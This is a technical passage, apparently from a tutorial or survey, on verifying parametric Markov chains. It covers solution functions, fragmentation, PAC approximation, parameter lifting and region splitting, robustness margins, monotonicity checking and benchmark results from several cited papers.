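
For win95pts, a network with 76 variables, researchers spread 200 parameters at random across the probability tables. Jansen and colleagues report that the solution function has about 7.5 million monomials of degree at most 16 and took about 400 seconds to compute. Salmani and Katoen obtained formulas with up to 380 parameters for other networks. Of the two established Bayesian network tools they compare, one handles at most two parameters in this task and the other doesn't support it.

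A chain with 29 states can still be harder to solve. *Fast Parametric Model Checking through Model Fragmentation* (Fang, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2021) describes a currency trading system with six operations, each of which can call two alternative web services and retry them when they fail. The model has 29 parameters, and neither PRISM nor Storm found its solution function within an hour. Loops are probably much of the reason. Retries produce denominators that the tools must combine repeatedly, whereas the chains built from Bayesian networks never return to an earlier state.

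### Computing the formula in pieces

The protocol's formula was easy to derive because the calculation went in stages, from an attempt to a chunk to the whole file. With z for the success of an attempt and u for the failure of a chunk, one can leave it in that form:

z = pK·pL,  u = (1 − z)⁵,  failure = 1 − (1 − u)².

Compositional methods do this automatically. An early version treated each strongly connected component (a maximal set of states that can all reach one another) separately. This doesn't help when a single component makes up most of the model.

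Fang and colleagues' method, fPMC, uses more flexible pieces called fragments. The system can enter a fragment only through one state, and from each exit state it either leaves the fragment or returns to the entry state. A fragment can contain several strongly connected components or part of one. fPMC uses Storm to compute the probability of reaching each exit from the entry, replaces the fragment with a single state, and then uses Storm again to solve the much smaller chain that remains. The final answer is a list of short formulas because fPMC doesn't substitute the partial results into one another.

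Where a model has no natural fragments, the tool inserts extra states or reroutes transitions without changing the probability of reaching the target. This isn't always possible. For example, a group of states cannot be split if every state in it has transitions to every other.

fPMC took 4.4 seconds on the trading system with 29 states, and evaluating the resulting formulas takes 1,456 arithmetic operations. It finished all 21 versions of this system within an hour each, while Storm finished 8 and PRISM finished 4. On the largest version that Storm could solve, fPMC took 10.7 seconds and Storm took 619.5. Evaluating fPMC's formulas for that version takes 7,508 operations, compared with 593,426 for Storm's. Storm was faster on the simplest version, taking 0.017 seconds while fPMC took 2.6.

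Fang and colleagues took a 92-state model of a vending machine with up to 75 parameters and replaced some of the parameters with fixed numbers. This model shows the effect of the number of parameters most clearly, because the chain stays the same.

| Share of the 75 parameters kept | Storm | fPMC |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 s | 48 s |
| 20% | 0.22 s | 57 s |
| 30% | 3.2 s | 58 s |
| 40% | 32 s | 57 s |
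| 50% | 1,674 s | 70 s |
| 60% | over an hour | 79 s |
| 100% | over an hour | 93 s |

These times come from a 2015 laptop and an older version of Storm, so the exact crossing point will have moved. The theory predicts this pattern for a method that handles the chain as a whole.

*Software Performability Analysis Using Fast Parametric Model Checking* (Fang, Calinescu and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to expected costs and times, and to properties such as finishing without an earlier error. It also added an automatic check for whether to split a model. By default, the tool passes any model with fewer than 30 parameters to Storm unsplit (University of York, *Getting Started*). This includes the 29-parameter trading system, which Storm failed to solve in an hour, so it is better to lower the limit for such a model.

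A long list of formulas is impossible to check by eye. Fang and colleagues checked theirs by substituting random parameter values and comparing the results with ordinary runs of PRISM and Storm on the same values. Anyone who computes a solution function can do the same in a few minutes.

### Approximating the formula

If even the pieces are too large, one can instead fit a polynomial to sampled values, as in the previous section. *PAC Approximation and DIRECT Optimization for Parametric Markov Models* (Chi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows how closely such a polynomial approximates the exact formula. A linear program chooses the coefficients that minimize the largest error at the sampled points. The resulting largest error, λ, is the error margin of the approximation.

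A PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee means that, with confidence 1 − η, the error exceeds λ on at most a fraction ε of the parameter values.

Their example is a cloud service that accepts a request with probability p and then repairs a fault with probability q. If the repair fails, the service may try the request again. The true probability of success is

p·q / (1 − p² + p²·q),

where p lies between 0.2 and 0.9 and q between 0.2 and 0.8. With ε and η both at 5%, a linear approximation needs 280 samples. One run produced −0.375 + 0.821p + 0.599q with λ = 0.090, and a second run with new samples produced different coefficients and λ = 0.098. A quadratic polynomial, from 400 samples, reduced λ to 0.034.

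At p = q = 0.2, the first linear approximation gives −0.091, which is not a possible probability. The true value is 0.041, so the error is 0.132, above the stated margin of 0.090. This does not violate the guarantee, which allows errors of any size on up to 5% of the region. The larger errors occur in a corner of the region, where the probability of success is lowest and a safety analyst would want to look first.

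Reducing η from 5% to one in ten billion greatly increases confidence but raises the number of samples for the linear fit only from 280 to about 1,080. Reducing ε to a tenth takes ten times as many samples and still leaves some of the region uncovered. Neither change reduces λ, because that requires a better-fitting function, such as a polynomial of higher degree. For a threshold of 1%, even the quadratic's margin of 0.034 is far too large.

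Chi and colleagues point out that the guarantee applies to a parameter value drawn at random, not to the one that gives the highest or lowest probability. To search for that value, they use an existing optimisation algorithm called DIRECT ("dividing rectangles"). It evaluates the centre of the region, cuts the region into thirds along its longest side, and evaluates the new centres. It then keeps dividing boxes that have a promising value at the centre or are large enough to contain one elsewhere. The algorithm needs no formula or derivatives, since an ordinary model checker can compute the probability at each point.

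The error in the result can be bounded if there is a known number L such that the probability changes by at most L times the distance between any two parameter values. The true extreme then differs from the best value found by at most L times the largest distance from the centre of a box to its corner. However, a safe value of L is hard to obtain, because an estimate based on the steepest slope between sampled points can miss a steeper slope elsewhere, which invalidates the bound.

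On 2,997 benchmark problems with a limit of ten minutes each, random sampling finished 1,979 and standard DIRECT finished 1,380. Of the 1,339 problems that both finished, DIRECT found a more extreme value in 1,127 and sampling in 59. The differences were mostly small, averaging 0.0046 for probabilities, but that is nearly half of the permitted failure probability when the threshold is 1%. Chi and colleagues therefore say that a guarantee for every parameter value in the region requires a separate verification step that is exhaustive or certified.

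## Proving that the guarantee holds throughout a range

Region verification means proving that a guarantee holds for every parameter value in a region. A single value that violates the guarantee disproves this, so it makes sense to look for one before attempting a proof.

The small chain by Heck and colleagues reaches its target in three steps with probability p · (1 − p) · q. Suppose that the target is a failure and that the guarantee requires a failure probability below 0.2. With p between 0.3 and 0.6 and q between 0.6 and 0.7, as before, the failure probability is highest at p = 0.5 and q = 0.7, where it is 0.175, so the guarantee holds. If the guarantee required a probability below 0.15, these values would refute it. In a model with thousands of states, nobody can find the maximum by inspection.

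Junges and colleagues call a region rejecting if the guarantee fails at every value in it, and inconsistent if the guarantee fails at some values and holds at others. Better measurements may narrow an inconsistent region to values at which the guarantee holds, but a rejecting region contains no such values. To prove that a region is rejecting, one verifies that the opposite requirement holds throughout it, which in the example is a failure probability of at least 0.2.

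### How hard the problem is

In general, region verification is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities over the real numbers has no solution. *The Complexity of Reachability in Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (Junges, Katoen and colleagues, 2020) proves the complementary result, that deciding whether some parameter values make a reachability probability at least as large as a given number is as hard as deciding whether such a system has a solution. This second problem is complete for a complexity class called the existential theory of the reals. Problems complete for this class are at least as hard as NP-complete problems, and the known algorithms for them take exponential time in the worst case.

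The proof works by hiding a polynomial in a Markov chain. Jansen and colleagues illustrate it with y − 2x²y, which has a negative coefficient and so can't directly describe probabilities. But it equals

2(1 − x)xy + 2(1 − x)y + 2(1 − y) + y − 2.

Adding 2 and dividing by 8 leaves the positive coefficients 2/8, 2/8, 2/8 and 1/8. These can be the probabilities of four branches, and the remaining 1/8 leads to a dead end. Inside the branches, every transition has probability x, 1 − x, y or 1 − y. The polynomial is at least t exactly when the chain reaches its target with probability at least (t + 2)/8. A fast method for such chains would therefore also work quickly for polynomials in general.

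The chain in this construction has no loops, and its transition probabilities are as simple as possible. *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (Schaefer, Cardinal and Miltzow, 2024) therefore lists the problem as complete for the class even for chains without loops and a threshold of 1/2. Restricting the search to graph-preserving values doesn't make it easier either. But violating a guarantee of "at most 1%" requires a probability strictly above 1%, and for strict comparisons Junges, Katoen and colleagues prove only that the search is NP-hard.

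If the number of parameters is fixed, the time needed to check the whole range grows only polynomially with the size of the chain. Interval Markov chains, in which every state has its own separate uncertainty, also take polynomial time, however many intervals they have. The difficulty thus comes from having many parameters that several states share.

### Asking a constraint solver for a counterexample

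An exact method is to write down what a violation would look like and let a program search for one. For the example, with x₀, x₁ and x₂ as the probabilities of failure from the three states along the path, the constraints are

x₀ = p · x₁,  x₁ = (1 − p) · x₂,  x₂ = q,
0.3 ≤ p ≤ 0.6,  0.6 ≤ q ≤ 0.7,
x₀ ≥ 0.2.

The first line is the chain's system of equations, the second is the region, and the third is the negation of the guarantee. An SMT solver, such as Z3, decides whether such constraints have a solution. These have none, which proves that the guarantee holds throughout the region. If 0.2 were replaced by 0.15, the solver would return values of p and q that violate the guarantee, and an ordinary model checker could confirm the violation.

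These constraints contain one unknown for every state and one for every parameter. Substituting the solution function removes the unknowns for the states and leaves p · (1 − p) · q ≥ 0.2 and the two ranges. But this requires computing the solution function first, and it may have millions of terms.

According to Jansen and colleagues, the solver approach does not scale beyond a few parameters. It can be slow even with one. Junges and colleagues timed it on Herman's protocol, in which processes in a ring pass tokens to their neighbours until only one token is left. In each step, a process that holds a token passes it on with probability p. The version with seven processes has one parameter and 129 states. On five of six ranges of p, the solver took between 12 and 53 seconds to decide whether the expected recovery time was at least 5 throughout the range. On the sixth, it had not finished after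 two minutes. When they used the solution function instead, it did not finish within two minutes on any of the six.

### Parameter lifting

Parameter lifting, which Tim Quatmann introduced with Junges and colleagues in 2016, replaces the hard problem with an easier one whose answer is more pessimistic. It starts by separating the occurrences of each parameter. In the example, the first and second states get separate copies of p, and each copy can take any value between 0.3 and 0.6. Since the two copies may also be equal, an upper limit on the failure probability with separate copies also holds for a shared p.

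Once a copy occurs in only one state, its lowest and highest values are the only ones that matter. To see why, consider a state s and let x be the probability of eventually failing from there. The system either fails without returning to s, with probability f, or returns to s first, with probability g, and then its prospects are x again. Hence x = f + g · x, or

x = f / (1 − g).

The copy affects only the single step out of s, so f and g are both linear in it. A quotient of two linear expressions either rises or falls over the whole interval, so we can move the copy to one end of its range without lowering the failure probability, and then do the same for the next copy. The argument fails for the original chain, where p occurs twice and the worst value, 0.5, is in the middle of the range.

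This leaves a choice between two values in each state, which is exactly what an MDP describes. In the first state of the example, one action continues towards the failure with probability 0.3 and the other with probability 0.6. The choice is between 0.7 and 0.4 in the second state, and between 0.6 and 0.7 in the third. A model checker then computes the largest and smallest failure probability over all policies:

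largest: 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.294
smallest: 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.072

The guarantee would hold throughout the region if the largest value were below 0.2, and it would fail everywhere if the smallest were 0.2 or more. Here 0.2 lies between the two, so the check is inconclusive. The largest value, 0.294, is the false alarm described earlier, which comes from setting p = 0.6 in the first state and p = 0.3 in the second.

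An upper bound can be far above the true maximum and still prove that a requirement holds. Jansen and colleagues describe a chain that can move back and forth between two states that share a parameter y. A low y makes reaching the target more likely in one state and less likely in the other. With y between 0.4 and 0.7 and a second parameter between 0.1 and 0.8, lifting gives an upper bound of 47/60, or about 0.783, on the probability of reaching the target. The true maximum is only 0.629, but the bound is low enough to prove in one check that the probability stays at or below a required 0.8.

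Lifting is exact when all copies of each parameter take the same value in the worst case. In the retransmission protocol, for instance, the worst policy chooses the lowest reliability everywhere. Suppose both reliabilities range from 0.835 to 0.865, which is roughly what 10,000 test messages on each channel can establish. The lifted bound is then the failure probability when both are 0.835, about 0.51%, so a single check proves the 1% guarantee for every combination of values in these ranges.

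Standard lifting requires the region to be a closed box and graph-preserving. Each transition probability must also be monotonic, meaning that it only rises or only falls as a parameter increases. Expressions such as p, 1 − p and p · q qualify, and they cover nearly all published examples. Lifting also works for models that already contain choices, but it then produces a two-player game instead of an MDP.

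### Speed and indecision

Junges and colleagues compared lifting with the two solver methods on 11 regions, six for Herman's protocol and five for a small version of the NAND circuit with 178 states and two parameters. The table shows five of the 11 regions. "Undecided" means the method finished without a proof in either direction.

| Model and region | Solver with all equations | Solver with solution function | Lifting |
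|---|---|---|---|
| Herman, 0.28 to 0.35 | 53.5 s | over 120 s | undecided, 0.01 s |
| Herman, 0.35 to 0.50 | 23.4 s | over 120 s | under 0.01 s |
| Herman, 0.80 to 0.90 | over 120 s | over 120 s | 0.01 s |
| NAND, 0.01 to 0.50 and 0.65 to 0.70 | 45.6 s | 0.13 s | undecided, 0.01 s |
| NAND, 0.01 to 0.50 and 0.75 to 0.90 | 4.6 s | 0.12 s | 0.01 s |

Lifting never took more than about a hundredth of a second and decided six of the 11 regions. Of the other five, two are inconsistent, so there was nothing to prove. Whether lifting succeeds depends less on a region's width than on how far its recovery times are from the threshold of 5. The range from 0.35 to 0.50 is about twice as wide as the one from 0.28 to 0.35, but its recovery times are further from the threshold.

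The solver remains useful as a fallback, but the best form of the constraints to give it depends heavily on the model. The solution function is impractical for Herman's protocol with seven processes, but much faster than the other form for the small NAND circuit.

### Splitting the region

When lifting is undecided, the usual remedy is to cut the region into smaller boxes and check each one. If the guarantee holds in every box, it holds in the whole region. Smaller boxes give better bounds because the two copies of p can't differ by as much. Heck and colleagues first cut the range of p at 0.4, which settles the lower part. They note that the upper part needs at least three further boxes, for a total of six checks. Cuts at 0.47 and 0.53 are enough:

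| Range of p | Lifted bound | True maximum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.6 | 0.294 | 0.175 | undecided |
| 0.3 to 0.4 | 0.196 | 0.168 | proved |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.252 | 0.175 | undecided |
| 0.4 to 0.47 | 0.1974 | 0.1744 | proved |
| 0.47 to 0.53 | 0.1966 | 0.175 | proved |
| 0.53 to 0.6 | 0.1974 | 0.1744 | proved |

Software doesn't know the best places to cut. A program that always halves the range of p needs nine checks.

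The effort increases as the threshold approaches the true maximum. For a box of width w around p = 0.5, the bound is 0.7 × (0.5 + w/2)², which exceeds 0.175 by about 0.35w. Proving "below 0.18" therefore requires boxes near the middle to be narrower than about 0.014, and proving "below 0.176" requires them to be narrower than about 0.003. If the threshold equals the maximum exactly, splitting may go on forever. Otherwise, it eventually finds a proof or a violating value.

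The number of parameters is usually a more serious obstacle. Each parameter whose range is halved doubles the number of boxes, so halving the ranges of 15 parameters turns one box into 32,768, and one round of halving is rarely enough. Jansen and colleagues consider lifting excellent for up to about 15 parameters, or for more if the shared parameters have little influence on the result.

In the 2016 experiments, Junges and colleagues repeatedly split the whole parameter space into boxes until they had sorted at least 95% of it into values that satisfy a requirement and values that violate it. A model of an anonymity protocol with 45 million states and two parameters needed 119 boxes and took 49 minutes. A version of the retransmission protocol with only 1,304 states but four parameters needed 1.25 million boxes and took 27 minutes at best.

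### Merging steps that share a parameter

Splitting reduces how much the copies of p can differ, but one can also merge transitions so that only one copy remains. In the example, the two transitions with probabilities p and 1 − p follow each other directly. Replacing them with a single transition of probability p · (1 − p) leaves the failure probability unchanged for every value of p. Between p = 0.3 and p = 0.6, this product ranges from 0.21 to 0.25, so the largest failure probability is exactly 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.175. One check therefore proves the guarantee without splitting.

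Standard lifting can't use the merged chain, because p · (1 − p) rises and then falls over the range. Checking only the two ends would give 0.21 and 0.24, and thus a maximum of 0.24 × 0.7 = 0.168. The true maximum is higher, so this check would "prove" false guarantees such as "below 0.17".

Generalized parameter lifting, which Heck and colleagues introduced in 2025, avoids this error. For each transition, it computes the interval of probabilities that the expression can take within the region. The result is an interval Markov chain instead of an MDP. To find the worst case in a state, the checker first gives each successor the lowest probability that its interval allows. It then distributes the remaining probability, starting with the successor from which failure is most likely and raising each one to its upper limit before moving to the next. It repeats this for all states until the failure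 probabilities settle.

The change also removes most of the conditions on the region. The method ignores any corners of a box where the probabilities don't add up to 1, because an interval chain contains only proper probability distributions. If a transition's probability can fall to zero, the system may get stuck in a set of states that it would otherwise leave, and the equations for the interval chain can have many solutions. The method finds all such sets, merges each into a single state, and adds a transition for the possibility of never leaving.

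The generalized method also makes states with many parameters much easier to handle. Standard lifting needs an action for every combination of extreme values, so a state with 20 parameters has about a million actions. Heck and colleagues tested a chain whose initial state chooses among n successors with n − 1 parameters. Standard lifting took 126 seconds for n = 23 and ran out of memory (32 GB) for n = 24. The generalized method took less than a second for every n up to 32.

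A parameter can now be a switch with the value 0 or 1, so one proof can cover many designs. Heck and colleagues analysed a power management system whose controller has 16 such switches, giving 65,536 possible designs. Two further parameters were the probability of starting to send packets, which ranged from 0.4 to 0.6, and the probability of continuing, which ranged from 0.7 to 0.9. The method proved the requirement for all designs and all values in 0.62 seconds, using 128 boxes, many of which covered several designs. Checking the designs one at a time took 698.51 seconds.

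On problems that both versions can handle, the generalized version takes 1.46 times as long on average, because each round of calculation is somewhat slower on an interval chain than on an MDP. A user with a simple model and a graph-preserving region therefore gains nothing by switching unless merging helps.

### The big-step transformation

Heck and colleagues automate the merging with what they call the big-step transformation. Starting from a state, the algorithm looks for a part of the chain that has no loops and contains only one parameter. It computes the probability of leaving this part through each exit, as a polynomial in that parameter, and replaces the steps in between with direct transitions to the exits. This is a restricted form of state elimination that stops at loops and at the next parameter to keep the expressions manageable. Continuing the merging to the end would produce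 the solution function, which gives exact bounds but may be an enormous formula.

The algorithm also regroups transitions so that a parameter comes into play before an unrelated random event. Heck and colleagues illustrate this with a commuter who takes the bike with probability p and otherwise the bus. The wind is favourable on half of all days, the bike is on time only in a favourable wind, and the bus is on time 40% of the time. The commuter is therefore on time with probability 0.5p + 0.4(1 − p), which is at least 0.4. If the model determines the wind first, lifting uses separate copies of p for the two kinds of day. The worst case is then to take the bus when the wind is favourable and the bike when it is unfavourable, which gives 0.2. Moving the choice of transport before the wind leaves one copy of p and restores the correct minimum of 0.4.

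The transformation never makes a bound worse. To ensure this, it leaves the order of different parameters along a path unchanged, because swapping p and q can either tighten or loosen a bound. However, the transformation takes time, and the polynomials can become long. The table shows results for proofs in which the threshold was only 0.00001 away from the worst value found by a search. The nrp benchmark has 100 parameters.

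| Model and range of each parameter | Time without merging | Time with merging | Boxes without | Boxes with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nrp, 0.1 to 0.9 | out of memory | 1.0 s | – | 1 |
| Refuelling, 0.000001 to 0.999999 | 255.5 s | 0.02 s | 2,288,977 | 1 |
| NAND, 0.1 to 0.9 | 100.5 s | 20.2 s | 97,753 | 57 |
| NAND, 0 to 0.8 | 0.5 s | 69.1 s | 173 | 65 |

The first row is the most striking because lifting normally struggles with more than about 15 parameters. Without merging, the method fails on nrp with only five parameters. Heck and colleagues report this failure as a timeout in their text but as a lack of memory in their detailed results. Even with merging, the five-parameter version ran out of memory on some ranges, although the method solved the 100-parameter version on the same ranges in about a second.

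The two NAND rows use the same circuit and differ only in the range. Merging reduces the number of boxes in both, but when 173 boxes are enough without merging, preparing and evaluating the long polynomials takes far more time than merging saves. On a four-parameter version of the retransmission protocol, with a more generous threshold, merging left the number of boxes at 67,669 and increased the time from 13.5 to 16.3 seconds. It seems sensible to try plain lifting for a few seconds first and to merge only if the number of boxes keeps growing.

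The threshold in a safety guarantee is often further from the worst value than it is in these tests. Increasing that distance from 0.00001 to 0.0001 for the refuelling model reduced the number of boxes the method without merging needed from 2.3 million to 169,761.

### Constant and drifting parameters

Merging p and 1 − p into p · (1 − p) assumes that p has the same value in both steps. The solution function and the constraint solver rely on the same assumption. If p depends on the weather, it could be 0.6 in the first step and 0.3 in the second. With q at 0.7, the probability of failure is then 0.294, which violates the guarantee of "below 0.2" even though p stays within its range and the proof is correct for constant p.

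Plain lifting also covers probabilities that change during a run. Such changes are realistic in some systems, since a radio channel can deteriorate during a transfer and drivers can lose patience with a robot that keeps blocking them. Junges, Katoen and colleagues see this extra freedom as a defect of interval models because it lets a coin's probability of heads depend on the memory of whoever flips it, which is indeed unrealistic for a coin.

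We can infer from the way lifting works that a lifted bound covers such drift. A policy in the lifted MDP can choose a different value at every step, even in a state the system has visited before. It can also match any value between the two extremes by choosing between them at random. Every way the parameters can change within their ranges during a run, including changes that depend on what has happened so far, therefore corresponds to some policy. Since the lifted bound is the maximum over all policies, none of these changes can produce a result above it.

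Splitting the region removes this protection against drift. Each of the six checks in the example proves the guarantee only for a p that stays within one box, such as 0.3 to 0.4 or 0.4 to 0.47. None of them covers a p that moves from 0.6 to 0.3, because it crosses from one box to another. Only a lifted check that succeeds on the full region, without splitting or merging, allows for drift across the full range. Running that check first and recording whether it succeeded is useful because the final answer, "the guarantee holds", looks the same either way.

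The guarantee still holds if p changes between runs, provided that it stays within the range and is constant during each run. Each run then has a failure probability below 0.2, so the average over all runs is also below 0.2.

For the retransmission protocol, the single check on the box from 0.835 to 0.865 proves the 0.51% bound for both constant and drifting reliabilities, as long as they stay within the box. A test in which 8,500 of 10,000 frames arrive shows that the average reliability is close to 0.85, but the channel could have spent a tenth of the test at 0.6 and the rest at about 0.88. A transfer that falls entirely within a bad period would then fail far more often than 0.51% of the time. To cover drift, the range has to include the channel's reliability in its worst periods, which the test's average does not reveal.

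## Finding how far the parameters can move before the guarantee fails

The retransmission protocol fails with probability at most 0.51% as long as both reliabilities stay between 0.835 and 0.865. The limit is 1%, so the reliabilities can fall somewhat further before the guarantee fails, and the margin measures how much further.

A single-parameter margin is the largest distance one parameter can move from its nominal value without breaking the guarantee, while all the others stay at theirs. The joint margin is the largest distance d such that the guarantee holds whenever every parameter is within d of its nominal value. The parameter values within this margin form a box centred on the nominal values.

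For the protocol, both follow from the solution function. The guarantee requires

1 − (1 − (1 − pK·pL)⁵)² ≤ 0.01.

For the guarantee to hold, a chunk may fail with probability at most 1 − √0.99, or about 0.00501. An attempt may therefore fail with probability at most the fifth root of that, or about 0.3467, so the guarantee holds exactly when pK·pL is at least about 0.6533.

If channel L stays at 0.85, channel K may fall to 0.6533 / 0.85, or about 0.769, a margin of 0.081. If both channels fall by the same amount, each may fall only to √0.6533, or about 0.808, a joint margin of 0.042. An engineer who calculated only the single-parameter margins might miss that the protocol fails 2.2% of the time when both channels are at 0.77.

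### Parameters on different scales

Using the same distance d for every parameter makes sense for two channel reliabilities, but not for the warehouse robot. Its guarantee holds when c ≤ 0.01(1 − m), with nominal values of 0.0008 for the collision probability c and 0.9 for the probability m of still moving. If only one parameter changes, c can rise by 0.0002 or m by 0.02. If both rise by the same amount, the margin is just under 0.0002 because c reaches its limit after such a small change, so the joint margin gives almost no information about how far m can vary.

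A better box gives each parameter a width proportional to its uncertainty. The margin is then the largest factor by which all the widths can be multiplied before the guarantee fails. If the estimates are good to within 0.0001 for c and 0.01 for m, this factor is exactly 1, since 0.0009 / (1 − 0.91) = 0.01. Each parameter can then move by half the margin it has when it varies alone. Choosing the widths requires a judgement about the measurements, so a report of a joint margin should state the widths used.

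### Growing the box by bisection

Most models have no formula that can be solved by hand, but region verification is enough to find the margin. If the guarantee holds in a box, it also holds in every box inside it, so a binary search over box sizes can find the largest one. The table shows this search for the protocol, starting with d = 0.1. Lifting is exact for this model, so the largest failure probability in each box is the one where both reliabilities are at their lowest.

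| d | Lowest reliability | Largest failure probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.75 | 3.18% | violated |
| 0.05 | 0.80 | 1.21% | violated |
| 0.025 | 0.825 | 0.66% | proved |
| 0.0375 | 0.8125 | 0.90% | proved |
| 0.04375 | 0.80625 | 1.05% | violated |
| 0.040625 | 0.809375 | 0.97% | proved |

After six checks, the margin is between 0.0406 and 0.0438. Ten more would narrow the gap to about three millionths.

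A check can be inconclusive, since failing to prove the guarantee does not show that it fails. The next step is to search the box for parameter values that violate the guarantee. If the search finds a violation, the margin can be no larger than the largest change in any one parameter needed to reach it. If it finds none, one can split the box and try again, or stop and report the lower and upper limits on the margin.

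The small chain from the previous section, which reaches a failure with probability p · (1 − p) · q, shows how far apart the limits can be. Suppose the nominal values are p = 0.4 and q = 0.65, and the failure probability must stay below 0.2. Without splitting, lifting proves the guarantee only up to d = 0.045, where its bound, (0.4 + d) · (0.6 + d) · (0.65 + d), reaches 0.2. The nearest violating values are p = 0.5 and q = 0.8, at a distance of 0.15. Splitting the boxes raises the lower limit towards the true margin of 0.15.

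Both numbers are useful, because the margin is 0.15 if p is constant and 0.045 if p can change between the two steps.

### From the margin to the number of tests

The joint margin shows how much testing the guarantee needs. In the protocol, only low reliabilities do harm, so each channel needs only a lower limit. The one-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance that the observed rate p̂ exceeds the true rate p by w or more:

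Pr(p̂ − p ≥ w) ≤ exp(−2nw²).

For 95% confidence in both limits together, each may be wrong with probability 2.5%. Setting w to the joint margin, 0.04176 before rounding, gives

n = ln(1 / 0.025) / (2 · 0.04176²) ≈ 1,058

test messages on each channel, provided that 85% of them arrive on both.

The observed rates may well be lower. If both are 0.84, the distance to 0.808 shrinks to 0.032 and the number of messages needed rises to 1,829. If both are 0.80, the guarantee fails at the best estimate, and further tests will help only if the first ones underestimated the true rates by chance. With the Clopper-Pearson limit, about 360 messages per channel are enough at an observed rate of 0.85. Whichever limit they use, the engineers have to fix the number of messages beforehand, because testing until the limit looks good enough makes the stated confidence too high.

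### When only one corner needs checking

Like a single transition probability, the failure probability of a whole model can be monotonic in the parameters, as it is for the protocol. If it is monotonic in every parameter, the worst values in a box lie at one known corner, and an ordinary model checker can evaluate that corner without region verification. If it is monotonic in only some parameters, one can fix those at their worst values and verify a region for the rest.

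Intuition about monotonicity is unreliable in models with thousands of states, but engineers often take monotonicity for granted. A solver can check whether the derivative of the solution function ever changes sign, but this requires having the solution function. Spel, Junges and Katoen (2019) prove in *Are Parametric Markov Chains Monotonic?* that deciding monotonicity is at least as hard as region verification. They therefore propose a test that takes less computation and can confirm monotonicity, but sometimes gives no answer.

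The test ranks the states by their probability of reaching the target. Consider a chain whose first state leads to A with probability p and to B otherwise. A leads to the target with probability p and to B otherwise, while B leads to the target with probability p and otherwise fails. A ranks at least as high as B because from A the system either reaches the target at once or moves to B. Raising p shifts probability from B to A in the first state, from B to the target in A, and from failure to the target in B. Each shift is toward a state that ranks at least as high, so the probability of reaching the target can only rise.

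Now suppose B leads to the target with probability 1 − p instead. The probability of reaching the target from A is then p + (1 − p)², which is 0.79 at p = 0.3, 0.75 at p = 0.5 and 0.91 at p = 0.9. Because the probability falls and then rises, these three ordinary model checks are enough to disprove monotonicity.

The program builds its ranking backwards from the target, using the fact that a state can't be better than its best successor or worse than its worst one. When it can't rank two successors, it continues with each possible order. If all the orders lead to the same verdict, it doesn't matter which is right. Otherwise, it tries to determine the order using sampled values, a constraint solver or the bounds from parameter lifting.

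On a retransmission model with 131,075 states, this took 13 seconds, whereas an attempt to compute the solution function ran out of memory. The test succeeded on all six sets of benchmarks that have monotonic parameters. Four other sets, including Herman's protocol and the NAND circuit, are not monotonic.

For a single box, knowing that the model is monotonic saves little time. When a parameter's effect has the same direction in every state, lifting is exact anyway, and Spel and colleagues estimate that checking the corner directly is only about 20% faster. They saved more time, up to a factor of ten, when dividing a whole parameter space into boxes. Jansen and colleagues caution that establishing monotonicity sometimes takes more time than it saves.

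*Analyzing Value Functions of States in Parametric Markov Chains* (Engelen, Pérez and Rao, 2025) reduces testing for monotonicity to checking whether one state is always at least as likely as another to reach the target. The paper's program merges states that it can easily recognise as always having equal probabilities of reaching the target. Merging preserves monotonicity and verification results, and in the paper's experiments it sped up both the monotonicity test and parameter lifting.

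### Searching for violating values

A search for a violation can use any method, even an unreliable one, because an ordinary model checker can confirm any violation found. Random sampling is the simplest method. Particle swarm optimisation evaluates a group of points at once and moves each one towards the best values found so far. Jansen and colleagues report that such methods can handle models with millions of states but become inefficient beyond roughly ten parameters.

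Gradient methods calculate how steeply the failure probability changes with each parameter, then move the parameters in the direction that raises it fastest. They do especially well on monotonic models, where the worst value is in a corner of the parameter region and every step leads towards it, and they do not require a proof of monotonicity.

Sequential convex programming uses the chain's equations. The difficulty in these equations is that they multiply a parameter by an unknown probability, as in x · p₁. Near a current guess of x̂ and p̂₁, a linear expression approximates the product:

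x̂ · p̂₁ + p̂₁ · (x − x̂) + x̂ · (p₁ − p̂₁).

For example, at x̂ = 0.5 and p̂₁ = 0.4, the product is 0.2. If x rises to 0.6 and p₁ to 0.5, the approximation gives 0.29, while the true product is 0.30. The error of 0.01 is the product of the two changes, so it is small when the changes are small.

Replacing all the products in this way turns the search into a linear program, which computers solve quickly even when it is very large. The method limits how far the solution can move from the guess. It also lets the solution break the equations slightly, at a penalty, because the approximated equations may have no exact solution. It then runs a model checker on the new parameter values. If the probability has improved, these values become the next guess. Otherwise, the method tries again with a smaller limit on the move. It can get stuck at a local optimum and then has to restart from a different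 guess.

Jansen and colleagues report that adding the model checker made the method several orders of magnitude faster, and that it now handles hundreds of thousands of states and tens of thousands of parameters. Methods for proving a region safe can handle far fewer parameters. For large models, an upper limit on the margin is therefore much easier to obtain than a lower one, and with thousands of parameters one may know where the guarantee fails without knowing a region where it holds.

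### Dividing the whole region

A margin describes only a box around the nominal values. The protocol also meets its guarantee with pK at 0.95 and pL at 0.70, although pL is then 0.15 below its nominal value. To find all such combinations, one can divide the region into boxes where the guarantee holds everywhere, boxes where it fails everywhere, and a remainder that is still unknown. Boxes can't exactly follow the border between safe and unsafe values because it is usually curved, so the program stops when the unknown part is small enough, for instance below 5%.

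Halving every undecided box wastes many checks, so Junges and colleagues first evaluate the model at a coarse grid of points. The program then proposes a box in which all the sampled points are safe, or all unsafe, and tries to prove that the rest of the box is the same. In their die example, the first proposed box seemed entirely unsafe, but the check found a safe point near (0.45, 0.52), which the program added to its samples before proposing smaller boxes. The program can form boxes by cutting the region into equal parts or by growing a rectangle from a corner until it meets a sample of the other kind. Large rectangles cover the region faster when their proofs succeed, but the proofs fail more often.

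In *PROPhESY*, Dehnert, Junges and colleagues applied an early version of this approach to the retransmission protocol, using the solution function and a constraint solver. After 80 rounds, the program had classified over 97% of all combinations of pK and pL.

Junges and colleagues later compared lifting with the two solver methods, allowing each an hour per model. The table shows how long each method took to classify 98% of the parameter space or, if it didn't reach 98% within the hour, the share it had classified.

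| Model | States | Parameters | Lifting | Solver with all equations | Solver with solution function |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herman, 5 processes | 33 | 1 | 66% | 1.3 s | 11.3 s |
| Herman, 9 processes | 513 | 1 | 56% | 0% | 0% |
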